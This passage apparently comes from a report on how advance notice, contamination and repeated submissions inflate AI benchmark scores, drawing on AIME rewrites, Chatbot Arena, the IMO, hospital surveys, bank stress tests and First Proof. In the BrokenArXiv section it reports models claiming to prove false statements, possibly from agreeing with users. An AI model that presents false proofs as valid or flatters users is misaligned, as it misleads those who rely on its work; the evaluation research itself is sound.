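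More recent twins show larger gaps on harder problems. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each existing problem into a template, a program that chooses new numbers for it, and a program that computes the answer, so that any number of new versions can be generated. The paper tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on problems from four sources. Two were the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school pupils whose problems circulate widely online. Another, Beyond-AIME, is at least as hard but much less widely used. The table shows average accuracy.

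| Source | Original problems | New versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

Scores on Beyond-AIME did not fall, as they should have if the rewriting itself made problems harder. All 16 models did worse on the new versions of both AIME exams, and scores fell twice as much on the older exam, which had circulated for longer. The pattern held when different language models did the rewriting. In one mistake that Cheng and colleagues examined, a model applied a step that works for the square grid in the original problem to a new version in which the grid wasn't square. A developer can cause this kind of error without copying any answers, by training a model on so many discussions of a problem that it applies the familiar solution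 where it no longer fits.

The ranking also changed, with GLM-4.6 falling from a tie for fourth to twelfth on AIME 2024. MiniMax M2 lost 29 points, about twice the average. The main weakness is that each AIME paper has only 30 problems. The published margins of error account for differences between models but not for the chance that a few problems became unusually hard when rewritten, so the 14-point figure is less certain than those margins suggest.

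Programming benchmarks show drops of a similar size. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats an experiment with MaxxBench, in which Lo and Lo made small changes, such as requiring lowercase file names, to 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The study does not describe any check that the altered tasks were equally hard, so part of the drop may come from added difficulty. The drop is therefore weaker evidence of tuning than the AIME results.

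The same study found more direct signs that test material had reached some models. Terminal-Bench 4.0 checks answers with hidden tests, and one task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, its response included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. An automated judge found such rules in the model's output during normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3.

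Contamination can change a ranking. Researchers asked four base models to answer questions from 20 benchmarks and then let them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, along with the reference solutions. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. A model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised, so the 16.6 points ERNIE lost are the most that the detected leaks could have added.

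Developers have responded to contamination by abandoning some tests. OpenAI published the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and gave it up about eighteen months later. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites both leaked training material and flawed tests.

Developers of AI agents can also fit a harness to old questions. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls this benchmark-specific adaptation and tests for it on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. The researchers wrote 10 new tasks by the original process and collected 19 more that extend the benchmark to physics, engineering and economics. An agent whose harness fits only the old tasks should do worse on the 10 new ones. If an agent does well on those but badly in the new subjects, its developers have probably fitted its harness to the original fields.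 The researchers also corrected 15 faulty tasks and dealt with 20 that allowed shortcuts, because faults and shortcuts can change scores too.

### Having access to the scorer

A developer who can submit a system repeatedly learns how this particular test will score it, which practice material cannot reveal. Singh and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena, where visitors' votes decide the scores. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model made by Cohere, where most of the researchers worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

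LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. This is true, but a developer who reports only the best of many scores tends to pick one that was raised by error. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11, so publishing the best of ten identical copies would add about 17 points on average.

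LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. This is compatible with the figure of 17, since scores become more precise as votes accumulate. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect and got much larger gains, but their paper gives the result as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, which can't both be right. LMArena objects that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose. The real submissions are better evidence, and they suggest that luck alone raises an Arena score by between 10 and 20 points.

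When the versions really differ, the developer gains more, and the two sides disagree about whether this is a problem. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, but the version visitors like best isn't necessarily the most capable. Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, complained that LMArena's first replies on social media skipped over best-of-many reporting. LMArena addressed it in a longer reply, saying that if more than 10 models had been tested in parallel before release, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. New votes reduce the error due to luck, but a benchmark that is run once gets none, so any luck stays in the published score.

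Singh and colleagues also measured how much training on the leaderboard's own data helps a model. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training material that came from Arena conversations. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging the answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, changed little, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively. The Arena data made the models better at the kind of request that Arena users send but not more knowledgeable, as one would expect from training on conversations.

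LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with no human voters, so the experiment can't show that a model would gain as much on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. That correlation comes from models built in many different ways, and it might be weaker for models trained specifically on Arena prompts. But old prompts do help to predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Companies also have unequal access to these prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%.

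### What early notice makes possible

Leaks like the one found in ERNIE's training and gains from repeated submissions are possible only once a benchmark's questions or scorer are available. Developers can practice on a known or guessed task type before then, and such practice produced the largest gain in the controlled experiments, 22 points on GSM8K. They can also study questions from earlier editions, but the AIME results suggest that part of what they learn will be useless or even misleading once the questions change.

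Giving companies more notice of a benchmark may raise their scores less than giving them more detail about it. Practice took little computing power compared with the original training, and its effects appeared quickly. Without practice, models needed about 1.3 × 10²² computing operations in their original training to score above guessing on MMLU. After 64,000 practice examples, they needed about 5.6 × 10²⁰, or 23 times fewer. A company that already has suitable examples could probably finish this work within a few weeks, so extending its notice from one month to three would probably add little to its score.

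Longer notice should help developers more when the task type is new. They have had years to build practice sets for MMLU-style questions and arithmetic, but nobody has one ready for a task that no benchmark has used before. Someone has to write the problems, check the answers and find out which kinds of practice help. Developers have time to do this if the organiser names the task six months ahead, but if the organiser announces only the date, they have to guess which practice set to build.

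### The missing experiment

An organiser could measure the effect of notice directly by giving teams different amounts of it before the same hidden test. The test should use a task type that no public benchmark covers, so teams don't start with years of practice. The organiser also needs a second test, never mentioned to the teams, that measures the same ability in a different form. For example, if the announced test asks for proofs, the second could ask systems to find errors in proofs.

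Every team would receive the same open-weight model, which it can download and modify, along with the same computing budget and a prize for a high score on the test. All the teams would begin work twelve weeks before the test. The organiser would assign them at random to six groups:

| Information given | Notice of two weeks | Notice of twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Date only | Group 1 | Group 2 |
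| Date and task type | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| Date, task type and sample questions | Group 5 | Group 6 |

Everyone starts at the same time, so the groups have equally long to work on their systems but learn about the test at different times. Another group would know only that a test might come at any time in the next six months. The organiser could collect that group's systems on the same day as the others' to see what difference naming a date makes.

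Let S be a team's gain on the announced test and M its gain on the companion test, both measured from the starting model and put on a common scale. The amount by which the announced score overstates progress is then

I = S − M.

If I is higher with twelve weeks' notice than with two, the extra time went at least partly into targeted tuning. If S and M rise together, the teams used the time to build better systems. The illustrative decision rule also predicts that notice will do more harm when teams know what to practise:

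(I₄ − I₃) − (I₂ − I₁) > 0,

where each number refers to a group in the table. A result close to zero would mean that publishing the task type doesn't make an early date any riskier.

This would take a lot of teams. Suppose that I varies between teams in the same group with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point effect, about the size of the newer models' lead on MMLU. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams needed for each length of notice is

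n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 7² ≈ 32,

or 64 in total. Testing the prediction about task type is harder because it compares two differences. An effect of the same size would require about 64 teams in each of groups 1 to 4, or 256 altogether. The organiser could manage with fewer by scoring every team on a practice test at the start and allowing for the teams' different levels of skill.

*NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025) describes a precedent for part of this design, a contest in which teams adapted language models and the organisers scored them in open, hidden and final stages. In a few categories, scores changed between stages by more than the organisers expected from the different numbers of questions. The overall winner came first in only one of eight categories. Researchers who test with few questions or only one kind of task could therefore mistake ordinary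 variation for an effect of advance notice.

A team in group 2 might also learn the task type from a friend in group 4, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. The organiser could make this less likely by putting all teams from the same university or company in one group, and could ask each team on test day what it had expected the task to be. The answers would also show how often people guess correctly from the date and the organiser's reputation, which is the probability that matters most for a date-only announcement.

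Volunteer teams with a small open-weight model may not behave like the largest AI companies, which have more money, larger collections of practice problems and more to gain from a high score. There are too few of these companies to divide into groups, but an organiser who plans a dozen tests could randomly choose which to announce two weeks ahead and which to announce twelve weeks ahead. Each company would then face both lengths of notice, so the organiser could compare its results on short notice with its results on long notice.

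The same experiment could measure the benefits of early notice. The organiser could invite some graders twelve weeks ahead and others two weeks ahead, record how many accept, and have those who do mark the same answers, including some with deliberate errors. If the graders with more notice accepted more often and caught more errors, the organiser could weigh that improvement against any extra tuning by the teams.

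## Tests with known dates: mathematics contests, hospital surveys and bank stress tests

Nobody has yet given teams different amounts of notice before the same AI benchmark, but several existing tests have dates known well in advance. The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for people under 20. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, and graders award up to seven points for each written proof, so a perfect score is 42. An AI developer who wants to try the olympiad knows the date, the task type and the broad scoring rule, and can study decades of past papers, but can't see the questions beforehand. Because everyone gets about the same notice every year, the olympiad shows what developers do with long notice of a familiar task, not how they would have done with less.

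### How Google and OpenAI prepared in 2025

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each reported 35 points, the threshold for a gold medal. Both systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth. At the 2024 olympiad Google's system solved four problems and needed two to three days, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a blog post that collects the companies' statements, describes how Google prepared. Google trained a version of its Gemini Deep Think model on additional data about multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. It also gave the model a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and included general tips on approaching IMO problems in its instructions. The extra training may help with other mathematics, but adding the tips is harness tuning for one contest.

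OpenAI said that it had not built its model for the olympiad, but its researcher Noam Brown wrote that the company had spent several months collecting and curating high-quality mathematical data and training on them. Hsu, a member of the team, told Scientific American that everything they did for the project also had to serve OpenAI's broader goal of building general AI. If they succeeded, much of the score gain from that training reflected real ability. To check, an outsider would need the model's scores on the olympiad and on other mathematical work, with and without that training.

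Models without this preparation did much worse. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests AI models on newly set contests, gave the same six problems to six publicly available models. Each model wrote 32 answers to each problem and compared them in a knockout tournament, and human experts graded the winner. GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the olympiad, scored highest with 16 points, below the 19 required for a bronze medal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3 points, and the other four models got 7 or fewer. One grader also looked at some of the answers before selection and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament.

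Google's prepared system thus beat its public model by about 22 points, but it also had more thinking time and newer methods, so we can't attribute the whole gap to preparation. Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, kept the model the same and changed the harness, the software that makes it check its own proof and repair the faults it finds. In an online discussion of the olympiad, commenters described a version in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the first five problems with hints, such as using induction on the first and analytic geometry on the second. A good harness can evidently get much more out of the same model. But somebody had to read those two problems before writing the hints, so an entrant could not have prepared them in advance.

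The gold-medal scores didn't require a leap in ability either. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* notes that the five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25 on a scale of olympiad difficulty, and that Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from that spring's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). On this account, the companies made their models' existing ability reliable for the contest. Some of that work is useful to anyone who wants correct proofs, but a score that depends on it is weak evidence of how the model performs for a user who hasn't done the same work.

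### The dispute over grading and announcements

Everyone knew the olympiad's date, but the organisers and developers had not settled how AI systems would take part. The olympiad's marking schemes are confidential, so only its own graders could mark AI proofs on the same terms as human ones. Joseph Myers wrote in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) on 28 June that developers who wanted such marking should have approached the organisers some time earlier. Brown said that the organisers had emailed OpenAI about two months before the contest, but only about a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. OpenAI was working on proofs in ordinary language and declined.

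Google arranged for the olympiad's graders to mark its answers. OpenAI recruited three former IMO medallists, who marked each proof independently and then had to agree on the score. OpenAI published its result after the closing ceremony but before the closing party, while Google waited until the following Monday.

Critics accused OpenAI of drawing attention away from the students. One critic, Mikhail Samin, wrote that companies working with the organisers had met them on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. Brown replied that OpenAI had not been part of any such agreement. He said it had spoken to one IMO board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the board's original request was to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their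 recognition. The newspaper Dawn (2025) carried both companies' scores on 23 July, so Google didn't wait until 28 July either, but Hassabis said the organisers had given it permission.

The accounts are compatible if the organisers told different companies different things. OpenAI could have found out what the others had agreed. Companies have a strong incentive to announce first, and OpenAI did receive most of the attention. An organiser who expects AI entrants can prevent the problem by publishing one embargo date for all of them along with the date of the test.

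The rush also affected how answers were checked. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, written by one of the officials who settle contestants' marks, describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to assess AI answers on the spot. Official marking takes longer because coordinators follow a confidential scheme, hear from team leaders and consult one another to keep the marks consistent. The coordinator also worried about selective publication, because companies can withhold bad results while a student's mark on a problem is published even if it is zero.

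Even official marks cover only the answers. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google's 35 points but said the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing power (Scientific American, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*). The mathematician Terence Tao explained why methods matter by imagining different rules for the students. Their team leader might give them several days, rewrite the questions, let them work together, or submit only the best of six attempts. He might also quietly withdraw the team if it did badly. Students who would normally miss a bronze medal might reliably win gold under some of these rules. Tao therefore declined to comment on results that companies reported themselves without disclosing their methods before the contest.

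His condition applies to the entrants. A company that announces its model, harness and number of attempts in advance can't quietly choose the best of many runs afterwards, and it has to report a failure or explain why it withdrew. An organiser can ask for these details in advance only if developers know the date, so early notice helps guard against best-of-many reporting, though it also gives developers more time to tune.

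The arrangements for 2026 were more orderly. According to The Standard, companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and the companies had to submit their answers within a time limit. Huawei reported full marks for its system Celia, and Xiaohongshu, a social media company entering for the first time, reported the same for dots-note-3.0. Xiaohongshu said it had sent its solutions to the organisers for grading and had allowed no human intervention. Seven of the 666 students had perfect scores. An investor, Deedy Das, separately gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points.

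With so many perfect scores, the olympiad can no longer rank the best systems or show which developers prepared most. A system that would have scored a perfect 42 without special preparation gains nothing from tuning. An organiser who wants to reduce the harm from early notice can make a test hard enough that no system gets full marks, but developers will then tune more because they still have points to gain.

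*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report on MathArena, describes different marking arrangements agreed with two undergraduate competitions in 2025. The organisers of the Miklós Schweitzer contest accepted one set of AI solutions and didn't tell the jury where it came from. The Putnam competition accepted six sets, and its jury knew that AI had written them. Concealing the source guards against graders marking AI work more harshly or leniently, but only if the proofs look like a student's. At the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI's proofs had such an odd, clipped style that graders would have spotted them at once.

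AI graders may eventually reduce the need to book people in advance. MathArena's staff checked the AI grading of the 2026 USAMO solutions by hand and found that a panel of three models had scored almost every solution correctly. The individual models were less reliable. Claude Opus 4.6's solutions scored 47.0% after human review, but Claude itself had given them 58.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had given them 66.1%. Organisers who use such graders still need people to check them, though probably fewer than if people did all the marking.

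### New questions of a familiar type

MathArena also measures how far scores on old contests overstate what models can do on new ones. Its team runs models within hours or a few days of a contest, so developers have almost no time to train on the questions. The leaderboard marks models released after the contest as possibly contaminated.

A simple comparison of two years would mix up contamination with changes in difficulty. Balunovic and colleagues separated them by using the scores of human contestants. If a model scores s on the 2025 paper, its expected score on the 2024 paper is

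F₂₀₂₄⁻¹(F₂₀₂₅(s)),

where F₂₀₂₅(s) is the share of people who scored below s in 2025, and F₂₀₂₄⁻¹ turns that share back into a score on the 2024 paper. Suppose a model's 2025 score beats 90% of contestants, and a person needed 60% on the 2024 paper to do as well. A model that gets 75% on the 2024 paper is then 15 points above expectation.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected, and a preview version of QwQ-32B scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. This fits contamination, because developers are less likely to have collected HMMT problems or answers from the web. The excess on the AIME is also fairly close to the average loss of 14 points that Cheng and colleagues found when they changed the numbers in the 2024 problems. This agreement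 is more convincing because the two methods have different weaknesses. MathArena's method assumes that a change in difficulty affects people and models alike, while rewriting a problem can accidentally make it harder.

New contests sometimes include problems similar to existing ones. The MathArena team searched the web for the 2025 questions and found close matches for eight AIME problems and one HMMT problem. Most of these problems were easy and hardly affected the scores.

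*ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) assembled thirteen exam papers from science contests, including the International Physics Olympiads of 2025 and 2026. Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, scored 25.2 out of 30 on the 2025 paper and 28.0 on the 2026 paper, which its developers can't have seen. If the model had memorised the 2025 answers, they didn't help enough to make its score on that paper the higher of the two. But the model received only text for the 2025 paper and text with images of the original pages for the 2026 paper, and the grading procedures also differed, so we can't use the scores to work out how much contamination there was.

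Zhao and colleagues also showed that a model's score on a familiar exam can depend on how the problems are presented. They gave models multi-part problems either whole or one part at a time, with the earlier answers kept in view. Models scored higher part by part in all 16 comparisons. On the 2025 physics paper, where a gold medal required 23.4 points, GPT-5.5 went from 20.8 to 25.6. A developer who knows that an exam has several linked parts can build this procedure into a harness months ahead, without seeing a question.

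New AIME questions, like the newly written version of GSM8K, stop a model from repeating old answers but don't remove the benefit of practice. Developers can train a model on many past AIME problems, which should raise its score on every edition, so MathArena's measure doesn't detect the advantage.

USAMO scores rose very fast between the 2025 and 2026 contests. The best model released before the March 2025 contest got just under 5%. On the 2026 paper, GPT-5.4 got 95% and GPT-5.5 got 98%, although OpenAI published GPT-5.5's system card in April, a month after the contest. Developers had a year to practise for an exam their models had publicly failed, but models also improved at many other things that year, so the USAMO scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from practice. Comparing them with scores on tests in less familiar formats gives some clues.

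*Beyond Benchmarks* includes two suitable tests, both based on the abstracts of recent research papers. ArXivMath questions have a definite answer, such as a number or formula. In BrokenArXiv, the model is asked to prove a result that has been changed from true to false, and it fails if it claims to have done so.

| Model | USAMO 2026 | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 74.1% | 71.7% |
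| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 58.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored almost the same on ArXivMath but were 21 points apart on the USAMO. OpenAI may have trained its model more heavily on olympiad proofs, or GPT-5.4 may really have been better at writing proofs, which ArXivMath doesn't test. The USAMO also has only six problems, which the MathArena team acknowledges is too few to compare models reliably.

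The BrokenArXiv scores are harder to reconcile with a general mastery of proof. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad solutions, yet it claimed to prove a false statement in more than three-fifths of the BrokenArXiv cases. Olympiad problems that ask for a proof can be assumed to have one, so practice on past papers does little to train a model to check whether a statement is true. Some of the failures may reflect a tendency to agree with the user more than weak mathematics, but a mathematician who relied on the model would have a false proof either way. An organiser could therefore run an unannounced test like this one alongside an announced test to check whether preparation produced wider ability.

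### Hospital surveys with and without notice

Unlike the contests, hospital inspections have a randomised comparison of notice and no notice. In Denmark, surveyors used to visit public hospitals to check whether they met national accreditation standards. A hospital that knows the date can tidy its records and remind its staff of the rules, so surprise visits might uncover more problems. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) tested this. The researchers invited every public hospital in the country and randomly assigned the 23 that agreed to take part, 12 to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. They randomised whole hospitals rather than wards because a hospital can't tell some wards the survey date and keep it secret from the rest.

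Nine trained surveyors, whom the researchers assigned to teams at random, checked 113 indicators of organisation, patient care and safety. The trial produced 16,202 usable measurements. The main result was the risk difference,

RD = p(unannounced) − p(announced),

where p is the proportion of measurements on which a hospital failed to meet the standard. If notice helped hospitals to hide problems, RD would be positive. It was −0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.51 to 1.31. On six standards critical to patient safety, it was −0.78 points, with an interval from −4.01 to 2.44. Surprise visits did not find more problems, and the main interval leaves room for only a small advantage.

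This is good evidence against a large effect of notice on Danish hospital surveys. The hospitals in both groups already knew the standards, and those without a date knew that surveyors might come because they had agreed to join the trial. In the terms of the earlier worked example, both groups knew the task type, and the trial varied only whether they knew the date. The example predicts that a known date will encourage a burst of tuning if the work is quick, effective and tied to one occasion. Much of what the surveyors checked depends on routines that hundreds of employees follow every day, and a hospital can't easily perfect those for a single week. Any improvement it does make will probably last until the next survey, whenever that is.

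The fish vendors had no such difficulty, because they could hide their hake from inspectors in minutes. AI developers are more like the vendors than the hospitals, since they can train a model on hundreds of thousands of practice problems within weeks, while no hospital can practise on that many imitation surveys. The Danish result is therefore reassuring about a benchmark only if developers would need to make slow, general improvements to raise their scores.

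*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compares Medicare patients admitted during the week of an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. It covers 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, inspected them without warning, so the study does not measure the effect of knowing the date in advance.

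Of the 244,787 patients admitted during survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the 1,462,339 admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers found a gap of 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), which would mean roughly 290 fewer deaths among the patients admitted in survey weeks. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. The researchers also assigned survey dates at random 1,000 times, and the real decrease was larger than 99.5% of those that arose by chance.

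Staff probably paid closer attention while inspectors were in the building. But none of these hospitals knew the date beforehand, so the study measures only the effect of being watched, not any added effect of notice. It does show that even an unannounced inspection may not capture ordinary performance, because people can change their behaviour once it begins. A benchmark organiser can avoid some of this by testing a model through its normal public service, provided the developer doesn't recognise the test.

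### Publishing the models behind bank stress tests

The dates of US bank stress tests have long been predictable, and the debate is about how much of their content to reveal. Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession by applying an economic scenario and its own models to a snapshot of each bank's balance sheet. The result helps set the bank's stress capital buffer, the capital it must hold on top of the regulatory minimum. Holding more capital usually lowers shareholders' returns, so banks have good reason to want a better result.

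In 2019 the Fed expanded its descriptions of its models but still didn't publish everything. It feared that banks would game the test, as in Leitner and Williams's model, or that they would all buy the same favoured assets and be exposed to the same shock. Banks objected that they couldn't predict or properly challenge a requirement that came from models they couldn't see. In December 2024 several banking and business associations sued the Fed over the lack of public comment.

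In October 2025 the Fed's Board proposed to publish full documentation of the models and to invite comments on important changes before using them. It also proposed to publish each year's scenarios for comment before the test. The Board argued that banks could plan their capital better if they understood why their requirements rose or fell, and that outside experts could find mistakes in the models. It acknowledged that banks might game the test but judged that the benefits of disclosure outweighed that risk.

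Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. He warned that banks would adjust their balance sheets to suit the published test, making it less demanding without anyone deciding to weaken it. He also expected that having to consult on changes would delay updating the models for new dangers. This second objection applies to benchmarks too, because an organiser that promises to publish every detail and consult developers about changes will find it harder to replace a task they have learned to exploit.

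In February 2026 the Board finalized the scenarios for that year's test after taking comments on them. It also voted to keep the banks' existing stress capital buffers until 2027, which gave it time to consider public comments on the models. The 2026 test therefore offers little evidence about gaming. Banks had seen the scenarios in advance, but a better result would not have lowered their buffers that year, so they had much less reason to optimize for the test.

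The Fed's proposal also reveals far more than a date-only announcement. A bank with the models and the scenario can estimate its own result before the test, then try out changes and keep those that help. For a developer, this would be like receiving the questions and the scoring program. But the changes affect the bank's actual business. If it sells profitable loans to improve its result, it loses the income, and many loans take years to be repaid. It can change its trading positions much faster, which makes it easier to game the test with trades. A developer can make a special version of a model for one test and leave the version that customers use unchanged, so tuning can cost a developer less than even a quick trade costs a bank.

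The proposal's change to the snapshot date does suit benchmarks. The Fed has traditionally taken its snapshot of the banks' balance sheets on 31 December, and a scenario published in October would give banks more than two months to adjust. The Board proposed moving the snapshot to 30 September, so banks would learn the scenario too late to change the balance sheet it applied to. A benchmark organiser can do much the same by announcing the date early, collecting the systems, and only then publishing the task type and sample questions. Graders would have months to plan and some time to practise on the samples, while developers could no longer tune their systems. The organiser would have to hold the complete system, including its harness, because a company that runs its own entry could still change the instructions after the details came out.

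## First Proof: four rounds announced in stages

First Proof, a test built on mathematicians' unpublished results, is the closest real case to a date-only announcement. In June 2026, and again in October, its organisers announced when the next round would take place and left most of the rules for later. Since the second round, they have run every system themselves. They changed much more than the length of notice between rounds, so the rounds don't amount to an experiment. But both entrants and organisers recorded how they used the time they had.

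The notices came out in this order.

| Date in 2026 | What First Proof made public | What the notice left out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Round one: ten questions, encrypted answers and the day the answers would appear | Any grading scheme |
| During February | Round two: 14 March as the day for details, and three aims | Test dates, proof length, grades |
| 14 March | Round two: tests in late May or early June, proofs of up to 8 pages, one attempt, four grades, a 14 April deadline for interested teams | The problems |
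| 10 June | Round two: problems, solutions, referee reports, code and logs. Round three: a window from August to October, with details due on 20 July | Exact test dates and changes to the rules |
| 14 October | Round three: results. Round four: the first half of January 2027, with open-weight and closed systems tested separately | Proof length, scoring, deadlines |

The February notice gave no test date but listed three aims: proof that systems had worked without human help, formal grading, and advance trials under zero data retention. Developers could already guess that answers a chatbot produced with a mathematician's guidance would no longer count.

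### Round one: eight days and few rules

On 5 February, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions and invited anyone to try them before the answers came out on 13 February. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that the questions were not yet a benchmark. They hoped to use the attempts to work out what format an answer should take and how to grade it.

They posted the answers at the same time, in encrypted form. Cryptographers call this a commitment. An organiser takes the answers m, chooses a secret key k and publishes

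c = Enc(k, m),

which nobody can read without the key. Once the organiser releases k, anyone can decrypt c and confirm that the answers are the ones posted at the start. A careful organiser also publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of m, so that it can't later produce a second key that unlocks a different text. The method shows that the answers existed before any entrant replied, though not that they are right. In First Proof's case it couldn't cover the grading, because the organisers hadn't decided how to grade.

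An organiser who has finished the rules could commit to them in the same way, by posting them encrypted along with the date and releasing the key after entrants have submitted their systems. Everyone could then check that the organiser hadn't changed the scoring after seeing who had entered.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an unplanned entry. The company was training a new model when the problems appeared, and one of its researchers, James Lee, tried them on it over the weekend. The model solved two. As training continued, it solved at least three more, by the team's estimate. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and passed work back and forth between it and ChatGPT. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI called this "a fast sprint" and conceded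 that the process was "not as clean as we would like". OpenAI first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but later decided it was wrong. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the researchers kept no clear records of their exchanges with the model. They later found a way to prompt it without human help, but had tried that on only one proof.

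Short notice is only part of the explanation, because Google had the same eight days. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a much tidier entry. The team pasted the problems unaltered into Aletheia, Google DeepMind's existing mathematics agent, and passed its output through a checking prompt fixed beforehand. Nobody intervened while it worked, and the team published the prompts and raw outputs. Most of the experts they consulted judged six of the ten problems solved. The lack of notice hurt OpenAI more because its model was still in training, while Google had a finished agent. It may not have lowered OpenAI's score much, but it left outsiders unable to say how much of the work the model had done.

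Feng and colleagues at Google still had to guess whether the rules let a human expert choose the best of several attempts. They concluded that the rules seemed to allow it, although it could bring a huge advantage that had little to do with the AI's ability. They ran two versions of Aletheia and named one preferred answer per problem. One version solved four problems and the other five, and choosing between their answers brought the total to six. Five of seven experts accepted the proof for problem 8. All seven largely agreed about the mathematics but interpreted "publishable after minor revisions" differently.

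The company also couldn't get internal permission to publish in time. The team emailed its solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, with one file mislabelled and another missing. Announcing the date earlier, even without the rules, would have helped with the permission problem, since a company can start its approval process as soon as it knows when it will need an answer.

### Round two: rules in March, tests in May

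The 14 March announcement settled most of what Google had been guessing at. Interested teams had a month to make contact, and the tests began on 28 May, 75 days after the announcement. 28 May was also the eligibility cut-off, and entrants could use only public models. According to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Nature* report, this requirement excluded Aletheia, and OpenAI was the only large technology company to take part.

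The organisers tested four systems. One was GPT-5.5 Pro, which they ran without a harness, using a prompt supplied by OpenAI. The other three were harnesses from university teams: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Momus from Princeton. The organisers copied each harness onto a fresh cloud machine, gave it a file containing the ten problems and stopped it after 24 hours. Each harness therefore had to run there without its team's help.

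In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) explain how they prepared for that. In their harness, GPT-5.5 Pro writes and revises a proof while a second copy, the critic, looks for gaps. The author model can also consult a panel of models from three companies or request a computation. Once the critic accepts a proof, a new critic that hasn't seen the earlier drafts reads it.

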